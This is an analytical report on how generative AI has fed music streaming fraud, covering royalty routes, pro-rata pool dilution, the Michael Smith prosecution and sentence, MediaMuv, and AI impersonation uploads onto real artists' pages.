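# Which intermediaries can stop AI-generated content fraud in digital distribution

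## How does an upload become a royalty payment, and who handles it on the way?

Streaming fraud means collecting music royalties by deception. The uploader may fake the audience, the artist or the ownership of the recording. People have done this for as long as streaming services have existed, but generative AI, which can turn a short text prompt into a finished song, has made it much easier. One person can now release thousands of tracks without performing on any of them. Similar schemes affect self-published books and podcasts, but music fraud is the best documented, through prosecutions, lawsuits and the platforms' own figures.

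A streaming royalty passes through several companies before reaching its recipient, and each sees only part of the transaction. Following one track from upload to payment shows who they are.

### From the upload to the play

Spotify typically receives music from record labels and distributors and pays royalties through them, whether the track was made by a band or by an AI music generator such as Suno or Udio. An uploader without a label therefore needs a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services and passes the royalties back. DistroKid, one of the largest, sends the audio file and its metadata (details such as the song title and artist name) to Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube Music, Amazon, Deezer, Tidal and others. It charges a yearly fee for unlimited uploads and passes on all the earnings, less banking fees and taxes. According to RouteNote's *DistroKid vs TuneCore*,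 a comparison from a competing distributor, DistroKid and its rival TuneCore both start at $24.99 a year for unlimited releases. CD Baby instead charges $9.99 per single and $14.99 per album, and keeps 9% of streaming revenue.

The choice between paying per release and paying for an unlimited plan hardly matters for a band with two albums, but it does for someone with ten thousand songs. Distributing those songs through CD Baby would cost $99,900 upfront as singles, or about $7,500 as twenty-track albums. With an unlimited plan, each additional song adds no cost.

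The uploader also writes the metadata, so the artist's name is whatever the uploader types, unless somebody checks it. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who pleaded guilty in 2026 to a large streaming fraud, released AI-generated songs under random artist names such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event", according to his indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). The streaming service uses the name to place the track on an artist page, so a track uploaded under a real artist's name can land on that artist's page.

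People or bots then play the track. The service counts each play over a minimum length as a stream and totals the streams at the end of each month.

### Two royalties for one play

Every stream earns two royalties, because the recording and the underlying song are separate property. Spotify allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties. About four-fifths of that goes to recordings and one-fifth to songwriting, which the industry calls publishing.

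Recording royalties follow the upload route in reverse. Spotify pays the distributor, which pays the uploader under a contract that Spotify never sees. Since April 2024, Spotify has excluded tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months from its recording royalty calculation.

Songwriting royalties are paid separately, and in the United States they come in two parts. Streaming services pay performing rights organisations for the public performance of a song, and pay the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the U.S. Copyright Office designated under a 2018 law, for its digital reproduction. According to the MLC's *How It Works*, songwriters or their publishers join and register their songs, and the services send in usage data and money each month. The MLC then matches the reported streams to registered songs, calculates what it owes, and pays. It has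 matched over 91% of the royalties it has received to a registered work. Some distributors also offer to collect this money; CD Baby keeps 15% of what comes in from the MLC.

Federal regulations make manipulated streams ineligible for these royalties, but the MLC calculates them from data the services supply, so a fake play the service doesn't catch can earn songwriting royalties too. Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum applies only to recordings, so a track with 900 plays a year earns nothing for its performer but can still earn a little for whoever registered the song.

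### The pro-rata pool

No major streaming service pays a fixed price per play. Each sets aside a share of its revenue and divides that sum among rights holders in proportion to their streams, an arrangement known as a pro-rata pool. The rule is short:

payment = pool × (the artist's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and listeners play 200 million streams. Each stream is then worth $0.005. If someone adds 2 million fake streams, the pool stays the same, the count rises to 202 million, and the value of a stream falls to about $0.00495.

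| Who | Streams | Payment before | Payment after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 2,000,000 fake | $0 | $9,900.99 | +$9,900.99 |
| Small artist | 10,000 | $50.00 | $49.50 | −$0.50 |
| Mid-sized artist | 1,000,000 | $5,000.00 | $4,950.50 | −$49.50 |
| Large record company | 60,000,000 | $300,000.00 | $297,029.70 | −$2,970.30 |

Every honest participant loses the same fraction, 2 parts in 202, or just under 1%. Together their losses equal the fraudster's takings.

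This does not take many bots. Smith estimated that each of his accounts could play about 636 songs a day. At that pace, about 105 accounts produce 2 million plays in a month, and each account brings in about $94, many times the price of a music subscription. The example leaves out the bots' own subscription fees, which would put a little back into the pool. It also assumes that the service catches none of the fake plays, whereas Spotify withholds royalties on any it detects. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) define a payment rule as fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers can never bring in more than their subscriptions cost, and they prove that the pro-rata rule is not fraud-proof.

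Cheating pays best for someone with no audience. An artist who already has half of the 200 million real streams would gain only $4,950 from the same 2 million fakes, because the fakes also reduce the value of the artist's real plays. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, shows this with a model in which artists can buy plays that the service fails to detect. When detection is weak enough for fraud to pay, only artists with few real streams cheat. Dilution also limits the total number of fake plays, because each new one lowers the value of all the others until another bot account costs more than it earns. That limit rises with the number of plays a bot can get away with compared with an ordinary listener, and bots can stream around the clock.

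The artist with a million streams loses $49.50 and will struggle to notice, since payments per stream already vary with the listener's country and subscription plan. Pursuing the loss would cost more than the loss itself. The streaming service pays out the same million dollars with or without the fake plays. The distributor loses nothing directly, and one on CD Baby's terms would earn about $891 in commission on the fake plays if nobody caught them. Penalties can change that calculation, but the royalty pool alone gives neither company a reason to look hard for fake plays.

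Large record companies are the exception, because they hold enough streams for the small losses to add up. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally*; a loss of the same 1% would be roughly $110 million a year. This is probably why the recording industry's trade bodies are the most vocal about fraud. In *End Streaming Fraud*, Oakley and Glazier, who head the international federation IFPI and the Recording Industry Association of America, describe fraudsters exploiting gaps all along the supply chain. Fraud also does damage outside the royalty pool. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, points out that fake plays skew the recommendation systems through which new artists find listeners, and the audience data they use to plan tours.

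### Three frauds, and what AI did to each

The example above is artificial streaming, in which the uploader owns the tracks and bots or paid operators supply the plays. AI mostly helps by letting the uploader release far more tracks. According to McEvoy, fraudsters used to upload a fairly small number of tracks and loop them, which was easy to spot because unknown songs by unknown artists suddenly had millions of plays. With a song generator, they can upload an enormous catalogue and play each track only a little. If 2 million monthly plays are spread over 10,000 songs, each gets 200, which looks like the modest following of a minor act. That is 2,400 plays a year, well over Spotify's minimum. The minimum does limit how thinly a fraudster can spread the plays, since at this volume no more than about 24,000 tracks could all qualify for recording royalties.

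In AI impersonation, someone releases AI-made music under a real person's name, voice or profile without permission. A convincing fake once required a good mimic and a recording session, but voice-cloning software has made both unnecessary. The listeners may be real fans, in which case bot detection won't catch the fraud. Spotify allows vocal impersonation only where the artist has authorised it. Unlike fraud that dilutes the royalty pool, impersonation has an obvious victim, who has good reason to complain on finding out.

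The remaining type is falsely claiming to own someone else's music. The fraudster uploads another artist's recording, perhaps lightly altered, or registers another writer's song with a collecting society. Universal Music Group, the world's largest record company, alleges something close to the first in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026 against the distributor DistroKid, not the uploaders. Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* takes its title from Universal's description of the company. According to Boles (2026), in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*, Universal accuses DistroKid of continuing to distribute sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings. DistroKid asked the court on December 4 to dismiss the case and called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong".

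AI has probably changed this type of fraud least, since anyone can alter a song's speed with ordinary audio software. Generative tools could help a thief rework a recording until matching software no longer recognises it, but the copies in Universal's complaint are much cruder. The industry is also acting against fraud on the songwriting side. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance's *Music Fight Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members* announces that the coalition, which has more than 35 member organisations, has extended its work to fraud in publishing.

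AI-made music is not fraudulent in itself. Spotify lets artists decide whether and how to use AI, but bars spam, impersonation and deception. Universal says its suit "is not about" clearly labelled AI music. Venable, an American law firm, argues in *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) that the harm arises when automated content is combined with automated listening, which distorts a payment system meant to reflect human attention. This describes artificial streaming well, but does not cover impersonators who attract real listeners.

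The strongest evidence for a closer link between AI music and fraud comes from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The French streaming service receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on its peak days in June 2026. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams on such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, against 8% across its whole catalogue, and concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading them. But Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, which reduces genuine listening and so raises the fraudulent share. The percentage would presumably be lower on a service that recommended AI songs freely, even with the same number of bots.

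### Where someone could stop it

A chokepoint is an intermediary that wrongdoers must use and that can stop them. Several intermediaries on the track's route are candidates. AI music generators could refuse requests for a known singer's voice or question customers who order tens of thousands of songs. Distributors can reject an upload, close an account or hold back a payment. Streaming services can take down a track and refuse to count its plays. Collecting societies, which handle songwriting royalties, can reject a song's registration or withhold what it earns. Payment firms, which move the royalties into the uploader's bank account, could insist on knowing who the uploader is.

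The suppliers of accounts and computing are easier to overlook because they never handle the music. Smith bought email addresses in bulk to register his bots and rented cloud computers to run them. He used virtual private networks to hide that they all operated from his home. He paid for their subscriptions with debit cards in dozens of invented names, telling the card company that these were his employees. Any of these firms might have noticed something odd, but none stood to lose royalties.

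Different frauds need different intermediaries. Someone who uploads a sped-up copy of a hit doesn't need an AI generator. An impersonator whose fake attracts real fans doesn't need bots, or the cloud computers and bulk email addresses used to run them. For all three frauds, an independent uploader who wants recording royalties from the major services normally has to go through a distributor, but someone making a false claim to another person's composition can go straight to a collecting society.

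The recording industry's Keep Music Sound campaign names only streaming services, content aggregators and distributors as the organisations with the data and leverage to prevent fraud. In September 2026 IFPI went further and launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, a set of anti-fraud commitments that would make distributors the main gatekeepers (Houghton, 2026, *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*). CD Baby, Universal, Sony and Warner signed. TuneCore and DistroKid were absent at the launch, although DistroKid handles an estimated 30% to 40% of all new music uploaded worldwide, by Houghton's figures.

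## What have the prosecuted schemes shown?

Courts have convicted very few people of stealing streaming royalties. Michael Smith's case is the best documented, because prosecutors quoted years of his emails when they charged him. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes his conviction as the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States and one of the first anywhere. Most of what follows comes from the indictment, whose details were never tested at trial because Smith pleaded guilty.

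### How Smith ran the bots

Smith started in 2017 with music he already had, and he needed fake subscribers to play it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, he bought email addresses in bulk, and registering accounts with them took so much typing that he paid workers abroad and accomplices in the United States to do it. In May 2017 he told one accomplice to "make up names and addresses", to keep them the same within each family, and to list everyone as over 18.

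The families mattered because streaming services sell family plans, which cover several people in one household for much less than separate subscriptions. Spotify's American family plan covered six people for $14.99 a month in 2017. At that price, the 1,040 accounts Smith had by that October would have required 174 plans and cost about $2,600 a month.

The debit cards for his invented employees came from a Manhattan financial firm. Between about 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million of royalties through a company bank account and onto the cards, an average of about $27,000 a month. If he spent all of it on family plans at the 2017 price, it would have bought about 1,800 plans, or nearly 11,000 accounts. Prosecutors put the number of active accounts at up to 10,000, which is close to that estimate. Prosecutors first alleged that over a thousand accounts were playing at once, but by the time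 of the sentencing the figure in the press was up to 10,000 at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*).

On October 20, 2017 Smith emailed himself a forecast of what the operation could earn. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, and each ran 20 bots. He reckoned that a bot could play 636 songs a day and that a play was worth half a cent:

52 cloud accounts × 20 bots × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day

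661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

To play 636 songs in 24 hours, one at a time, a bot needs tracks that average about two minutes and 16 seconds. The forecast therefore assumes that bots run nonstop and either play short tracks or cut tracks off early. Half a cent a play also turned out to be optimistic. In February 2024 Smith boasted that his music had earned $12 million from over 4 billion streams since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

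### Why he needed so many songs

Smith did not have enough music to hide that many plays. If the bots had played only two albums of twelve songs each, every song would have had 27,560 plays a day, although hardly anyone had heard of the artist. Spread over 100,000 songs, the same plays come to fewer than seven per song per day. Smith knew the risk from experience, and wrote to an accomplice in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

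Before turning to AI, Smith ran the bots on a music publicist's catalogue, and later he offered fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither brought in enough songs. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, whom prosecutors describe as co-conspirators but do not name. The bots began playing AI-generated tracks around October of that year. The promoter called the early plays a "proof of concept" and, after hundreds of thousands of them, told Smith that the model worked.

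A contract followed on February 1, 2019. The AI company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. Smith would own them outright, provide the song titles and artist names, and pay the company $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, 10,000 songs cost 20 cents each. Once revenue passed about $13,300 a month, the 15% share exceeded the minimum, so if the prosecutors are right, the company best placed to question such a large order earned more when the bots played more.

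The files arrived with names made of random letters and numbers, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygophyceae", "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyzomys". In March 2019 the chief executive wrote, "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music' ;)." By August 2020 he was telling Smith that the songs were 10 to 20 times better and could now have vocals. Prosecutors argue that the improvement made detection less likely. It may not have mattered much at first, because all the warnings they describe before 2023 concerned suspicious plays rather than the sound of the music.

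In June 2019 Smith reported 88 million streams so far and earnings of about $110,000 a month, with 10% going to each of his two partners. He asked for another 10,000 songs to "spread this out more". At his own figure of half a cent per play, $110,000 a month is 22 million plays, or roughly 730,000 a day. That is only about a tenth more than he had forecast in 2017, before he had any AI music. In its first months, then, AI music seems to have changed which songs got the plays more than it changed the total number of plays.

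The scheme had grown by 2023. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the bots produced 80.9 million streams in a single month that year. According to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), the month was April and the figure covers only family plans on YouTube Music. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million streams from the same plans that month. On those plans alone, Smith was getting nearly nine times as many streams as Swift and about four times his 2017 forecast. At 636 streams a day each, this would take more than 4,200 bots running without a break.

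Any one of his songs would still have looked ordinary. Prosecutors say he had hundreds of thousands of AI tracks. Even if only 200,000 were in use, each would have averaged about 13 plays a day that month. The scheme would have stood out only to someone who could add up plays across thousands of invented artists, or who noticed how many family accounts were playing music nobody else listened to.

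### Who noticed, and what happened next

Several companies did notice something. The first four rows below come from the indictment, apart from the YouTube Music figure.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A Manhattan distributor | Told Smith that one of his songs fitted the pattern of streaming abuse | He denied any intention of fraud and asked it to release the song anyway |
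| October 2018 | The same distributor, after reports from several services | Told him that it planned to remove all his releases | He denied everything and asked how to appeal; his bots began playing AI tracks around the same time |
| March 2019 | A streaming service | Told a different distributor that it believed he had committed fraud, and withheld money, by his own account | He denied it and demanded that the service reinstate his music; by June he was making about $110,000 a month |
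| March–April 2023 | The MLC | Stopped paying him and questioned him | His representatives denied it; in April his tracks had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans |
| September 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Charged him | He pleaded guilty in March 2026 |

Smith was charged six and a half years after the distributor's first message. In 2024 he boasted of having made $12 million since 2019, so by his own count he earned all of it after a distributor had told him that it planned to remove his music.

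Novaknown concludes that the detection system worked and that Smith learned from the October 2018 warning how to avoid another. The evidence is an email in which he asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". But he sent it on October 4, and prosecutors date the warning only to "in or about October 2018", so the email may have come first. He had also started working with the AI company earlier that year. The March 2018 message is more likely to have been the source of that lesson, since he learned from it that a distributor was looking at the plays of individual songs.

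Prosecutors also do not mention whether the distributor removed Smith's releases after its October warning. By the following March, he was working with another distributor. The Manhattan company might have dropped him, or he might have been using several distributors at once.

The streaming service that acted in March 2019 seems to have gone further than the distributors. Smith complained that it had "withheld money that is owed to me" and asked it to reinstate his music, so it had probably taken the music down. Novaknown's account, in which the services kept paying, is therefore a little unfair to this one. But Smith's denials at the time were about "my two albums", so the service had apparently caught music he released under his own name, with too many plays on too few songs. His AI catalogue was already running under other names, and three months later it was making him more than a million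 dollars a year.

Nothing in the indictment suggests that the companies told one another about Smith, except when a service complained to the distributor that had sent it the music. On March 3, 2023, five years after the Manhattan company first flagged him, a Florida distributor accepted his promise not to engage in fraudulent streaming. The MLC stopped his payments that same spring. A new distributor had no obvious way of learning any of this.

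The MLC was better placed than the others to detect the fraud because it deals in compositions. On the streaming services, Smith's songs belonged to thousands of artists, but somebody had to register as the writer to collect the songwriting royalties. Smith's representatives were soon explaining to the MLC how he composed and recorded so quickly. They insisted that none of his songs were computer-generated, and one wrote, "Mike is the 'human' author!" They also argued that he used the same promoters as the major labels, who would never do anything improper. The distributor iMusician credits the MLC with an important part in uncovering the fraud.

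His distributors may have had a similar view. However many artist names he invented, the recording royalties still had to reach him. If one distributor carried most of the catalogue, it could have seen one customer earning money from an enormous number of obscure acts, a pattern that a streaming service looking at artists one by one would miss. The court papers do not show how he divided his songs among distributors, so this is a guess.

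Smith and his representative responded to accusations by demanding proof. In 2019 Smith told the streaming service that it had slandered him and given him no chance to defend himself, and in 2023 his representative complained that the MLC's staff refused to produce any documents. These were lies, but an honest artist with a suspicious spike in plays would write much the same emails. Companies have a reason to keep their evidence private, since it would show a fraudster what to change. This leaves them to decide whom to believe without a discussion of the evidence that might settle the question. Of the companies in the table, only the streaming service and the MLC clearly held back any money while they decided.

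### The plea and the sentence

The indictment charged Smith with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. In American law, wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by false pretences. The laundering count concerned the royalties he had spent on more bot accounts.

Playing songs with a bot breaks a streaming service's rules, but the criminal case against Smith depended on his lies. He gave false names to open accounts, agreed to terms that banned manipulated streams, and told distributors, a streaming service and the MLC that his plays were real. The companies' contracts and questions did not stop him, but they gave prosecutors his false statements in writing.

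On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m using hundreds of thousands of AI*. The three original counts had carried up to 20 years each, according to iMusician. "I knew that it was illegal to lie to get money," Smith told the judge, as reported by CMU, a music business news service.

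He also agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. The Music Network, an Australian trade publication, reports that he risked three years of supervised release and a fine of up to $250,000 as well. The forfeiture is smaller than two figures that appeared earlier in the case, but it is the only one of the three that both sides accepted. Prosecutors alleged more than $10 million, according to *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (Neumeister, 2024), an Associated Press report of the arrest, and Smith had boasted of $12 million.

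The expected prison term under Smith's plea agreement was 46 to 57 months, according to the magazine Complex, and prosecutors asked for at least 46. His lawyers asked for no prison time. In a letter to the court quoted by Novaknown, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and said "no individual artist or songwriter suffered meaningful financial harm". They added that major labels and publishers had used artificial streaming too, and that the court should not punish one man for the "ills of an industry". Cooke reports that they also argued the "enormous media attention" was already a deterrent.

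Smith's lawyers had a point that individual losses were small. If he had taken all $8.09 million from the roughly $11 billion that Spotify paid out in 2025, each artist would have lost about seven cents of every $100. He took it from several services over seven years, so the real loss per artist was even smaller. But the same is true of any theft from a large enough shared fund, and Smith had deliberately spread his plays so that no song would stand out. Novaknown quotes Judge John G. Koeltl as replying, "The victims are the artists." Federal sentencing guidelines for fraud are also based mainly on the total loss, which here was large.

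The prosecutor, Nicholas Chiuchiolo, stressed how long the scheme had lasted and that Smith had lied when streaming services questioned him. Judge Koeltl also emphasized its length and called the fraud "extremely serious". On October 6, 2026, he sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison; prosecutors had sought 46. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal charge over streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence". The tool was a song generator whose supplier called its output instant music.

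Smith told the court he had lied and cut corners and was deeply sorry. He said he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million. This suggests that he no longer has all of it, and that a court order can't recover all of the artists' money from what he has left.

### Denmark and Arizona

Cooke notes that Danish authorities prosecuted a streaming fraudster before the Americans charged Smith. In 2024, a court in Aarhus convicted a man of collecting royalties on plays that had no real listeners and sentenced him to 18 months, which a higher court raised to two years on appeal. Danish courts often suspend part of a prison term, so the two-year sentence need not mean more time in prison than Smith's. The Danish man had fewer than 700 tracks, some of them altered copies of other musicians' recordings. With so few tracks, his fake plays were concentrated on each one, a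 weakness that Smith bought AI songs to avoid.

In Arizona, two men operating as MediaMuv took more than $20 million in YouTube royalties by falsely claiming the rights to more than 50,000 songs, many of them by Latin American artists. They signed up with AdRev, a company that manages music rights on YouTube. When people watched videos containing those songs, YouTube paid royalties to AdRev, which passed them to the two men. Both pleaded guilty to federal charges, and in 2023 a court sentenced one to 70 months in prison and the other to 46. Cooke can still call Smith's the first American conviction for streaming fraud because the MediaMuv men lied about who owned the music and did not fake listeners.

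Bot-detection software would have found nothing wrong with MediaMuv's plays. AdRev could have caught that Arizona fraud by asking for proof of ownership when two unknown men first claimed to control tens of thousands of other people's songs. The same check would have done little against Smith, who could prove he owned his recordings because he had a contract with the company that made them. His fraud was detectable only from the plays and the size of his catalogue.

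The Danish and Arizona schemes also show that much of this fraud works without generative AI. The largest of the three schemes used songs that human musicians had written and recorded. AI gave Smith a vast catalogue that he legally owned, so no rights holder was likely to complain.

### Does prosecution deter?

The Music Fights Fraud Alliance told Koeltl that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages people to manipulate streams, and argued for prison on that basis. Its members lose money to fraud and so have reason to want heavy sentences, but the claim is plausible. Smith continued for years after his first warning, and in that time he faced nothing worse than companies withholding some money and, it seems, taking down some of his music.

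A rough calculation shows why the length of the sentence may be the wrong thing to argue about. Take a fraudster who expects to make Smith's forecast of $1.2 million in a year. If a court convicts him, he forfeits all of it and goes to prison. Let p be his chance of conviction and V the sum he would pay to avoid the prison term. The fraud is worth attempting, in purely financial terms, when

(1 − p) × $1.2 million > p × V

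With a 1% chance of conviction, prison deters him only if the amount he would pay to avoid it, V, is about $119 million. The required V falls to about $11 million at a 10% chance and $1.2 million at 50%. Doubling the sentence might at most double V, while raising the chance of conviction from 1% to 10% cuts the required V by a factor of eleven. Real people do not decide like this, and many underestimate the chance of being caught, but criminologists studying other crimes have generally also found that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity.

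Nobody knows how likely a streaming fraudster is to be convicted. Convictions are so few that the likelihood must be low if fraud is anywhere near as common as the streaming services report. The risk also varies between fraudsters. Smith took millions while living in the United States, used an American card company, moved the money through an American bank and put his plans in emails. Someone who makes a few hundred dollars a month from another country, and writes less down, faces a far smaller risk. The people who reach court are likely to be the greediest and most careless, so they are a poor guide to everyone else.

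Smith's arrest made international news in September 2024, but there is little sign so far that it changed much. Deezer judged that up to 85% of the streams on AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the figure would have been without the arrest, and Smith was not sentenced to prison until October 2026. The defence's claim that publicity was enough of a deterrent and the industry's claim that only prison would deter fraud are both untested.

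Prosecuting the people who supply fraudsters would matter more, since one supplier can serve many of them. Smith had hoped to become a supplier by selling fake plays to other musicians. Cooke notes that regulators and industry groups have taken legal action against companies that sell such plays. But when Smith pleaded guilty, CMU reported that it was still unclear which distributors he had used and whether his co-conspirators, including the AI company's chief executive, would face charges. If nobody else is held responsible for the scheme, AI companies that take a share of a suspicious customer's royalties will have learned little from it about their own legal risk.

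An opinion piece on Hypebot, a music industry site, calls prosecutions like Smith's necessary but argues that they deal with individuals, while the pro-rata payment model makes manipulation predictable. The Smith case supports at least the point about individuals. The charges ended one man's scheme after about seven years, but they did not require the card company to check that his employees existed, or the next distributor to find out why the last one had complained. A company that made either check in 2018 could have cost Smith far more money than the court did, and far sooner.

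## How do AI fakes end up under real artists' names?

Michael Smith invented his artists, so no real artist could complain. But invented artists have no fans, so he had to supply the listeners himself. An impersonator avoids that expense by releasing a track under the name of a musician people already follow. The impersonator doesn't need to hack anything, because streaming services go by the artist name the uploader typed in, and usually nobody along the way asks for proof that the uploader is connected to the artist.

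### What the upload form asks

On September 10, 2026, a single called "Riding High" appeared on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn, without the band's knowledge. Maiberg, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media, had made the song by giving a simple prompt to the song generator Udio, then released it on the band's pages on Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music (Maiberg, 2026, *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*). All four services carried it even though the singer's voice was different, the song sounded nothing like the band, and the cover clashed with the band's usual artwork.

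Hearing Things' *Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?* describes a reporter's test of DistroKid's upload form. John Ross of the band Wild Pink had found a stranger's party song, "Vibe Check", on the band's pages and wondered whether he should change his Spotify password. The reporter interviewing him, who also released music through DistroKid for $3.75 a month, decided to see how far an impostor would get. The reporter uploaded a recording of their interview and chose Wild Pink as the artist. DistroKid showed Ross's photo and the title of his latest album and asked whether this was the right Wild Pink. The reporter said yes, then ticked two boxes to promise that the uploader had made the recording and could collect its royalties, and that the release used no other artist's name without approval. The reporter stopped before clicking "Continue", the only step left.

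A new password would not have helped Ross, because the uploader never logs in to the artist's account. DistroKid's question about the right Wild Pink is presumably meant to distinguish bands that share a name. It does that well if the uploader is honest, but an impostor can use it to make sure of targeting the right band. The form also let the reporter claim to be the song's writer and owner while naming Wild Pink as the artist, so any royalties would have gone to the reporter's bank account.

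Streaming services could stop many fakes by refusing any release that didn't come from the distributor an artist used last time. But this could also block real releases, because bands change distributors, a musician may make one album for a label and put out the next alone, and guest appearances put one artist's name on another's release. Any check has to allow for all of these cases.

Paul Bender, an Australian musician, found four AI-generated songs on the profiles of his band The Sweet Enoughs in 2025. In AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025), he complains that streaming lacks the two-factor authentication that other industries use. About 24,000 people signed his petition for better security. But a second login step at the distributor would only confirm that the impostor owns the account, so the confirmation request would have to go to the artist to be useful.

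Once a fake is on a real artist's page, the service promotes it to that artist's followers. They get notifications, and Spotify's Release Radar playlist offers them the new song. A track by an invented artist would have no followers to reach. In March 2026 a listener wrote to a music newsletter that nine of the 65 tracks on his Release Radar were fakes under the names of jazz musicians, according to The Honest Broker's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?* (2026). His case was probably unusual, since the impostors seemed to be concentrating on jazz that week.

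### Emily Portman's two albums

In July 2025, a fan wrote to the English folk singer Emily Portman to praise a new album that she had not made. The BBC's *Fans loved her new album. The thing was, she hadn't released one* reports that the album, *Orca*, had ten tracks with titles such as "Sprig of Thyme" and "Silent Hearth", which she found uncomfortably close to what she might have chosen. The voice was slightly off, but the singing was similar to her style. The credits listed her as performer, writer and copyright holder, and named a producer, Freddie Howells, who has left no trace online.

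A few days later a second album appeared on her pages, with 20 instrumental tracks, and much less effort had gone into making it sound like her. Portman filed copyright complaints against both albums. Some services removed them quickly, but Spotify took three weeks, and she still had not regained control of her profile there when the BBC spoke to her. One listener who had been playing *Orca* on repeat emailed to ask where it had gone.

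Whoever uploaded the album was due the royalties. No track passed 2,000 plays on Spotify, so the BBC put the maximum at about $6 a track, or $60 for the album, though the real figure may be lower because of Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum for royalties. Portman expected her next genuine album to cost at least £10,000. Neither the BBC nor AFP identifies the distributor, and Portman never found out who uploaded the album.

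Spotify said the albums had gone to the wrong Emily Portman. Another singer has that name, but the music didn't sound like hers either, and it never appeared on her profile. Such mix-ups do happen, and it is hard to tell one from an impersonation using the metadata alone; somebody may have to ask the uploader.

A group of fakes from the same summer is harder to explain as an accident. Josh Kaufman, a producer who played on Taylor Swift's *Folklore*, found a song called "Someone Who's Love Me" on his profile. Similar tracks appeared under the names of Jeff Tweedy, Iron & Wine, Father John Misty and Jakob Dylan. They shared a style of AI artwork and came from three record labels. Many credited the same songwriter, Zyan Maliq Mahardika, whose name was also on songs imitating Christian musicians and metalcore bands. Spotify removed the folk-rock tracks as impersonation, raised the matter with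 a distributor it did not name, and said it would drop any distributor that repeatedly allowed such content.

A distributor could have used the shared songwriter as a clue. If one credited writer released new songs with half a dozen established acts at once, and none of them had worked with that writer before, a distributor would have good reason to phone and check.

### Small sums, many pages

Ormella, a British singer-songwriter with 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live recording from her living room in January 2026. Days later, an AI song appeared on her profile, and fans began asking whether it was her. Chow (2026) reports in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back* that the song had about a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars. Ormella said the same recording had turned up on another singer's pages with a different title and cover.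 She said her problem was having "enough of an audience that will listen" without being famous enough for anyone to protect her accounts.

Reusing the song makes financial sense. At about 0.3 cents a play, a thousand plays earn $3. The reporter's DistroKid plan costs $45 a year, so covering it would take 15,000 plays, or fifteen fakes that each got as many plays as Ormella's did in a day. An impostor using many artists' names might need a more expensive plan, but each additional fake takes hardly any effort if the same song can be used for every artist.

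Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at the research company Midia, told the BBC that impostors hope for hundreds of thousands of streams and pick lesser-known artists because a superstar could reach Spotify immediately. The sums in Portman's and Ormella's cases are far below that. Perhaps most fakes fail and a few earn enough to cover the rest. A representative of the trade body UK Music suggested to AFP that bots may add to the real fans' plays. Both explanations are guesses, because nobody has published the accounts of an impersonation business.

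Impostors have also released AI songs as the work of famous artists such as Taylor Swift, celebrities and dead jazz musicians. A volunteer group called Odette Child has tracked more than 300 of these songs since July 2026, according to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026). Sony Music said in March 2026 that it had asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs impersonating its artists. That figure doesn't show how many songs the services took down, and it may include voice clones released on pages other than the artists' own. A large record company like Sony can pay people to look for fakes, while Portman, Ormella and Kaufman all found out from their fans.

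### Murphy Campbell and the cloned voice

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found AI covers of her songs on her Spotify profile in January 2026. She suspects that someone copied her performances from YouTube, put them through voice-cloning software and uploaded the results under her name. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) also describes later events, for which a different person may have been responsible.

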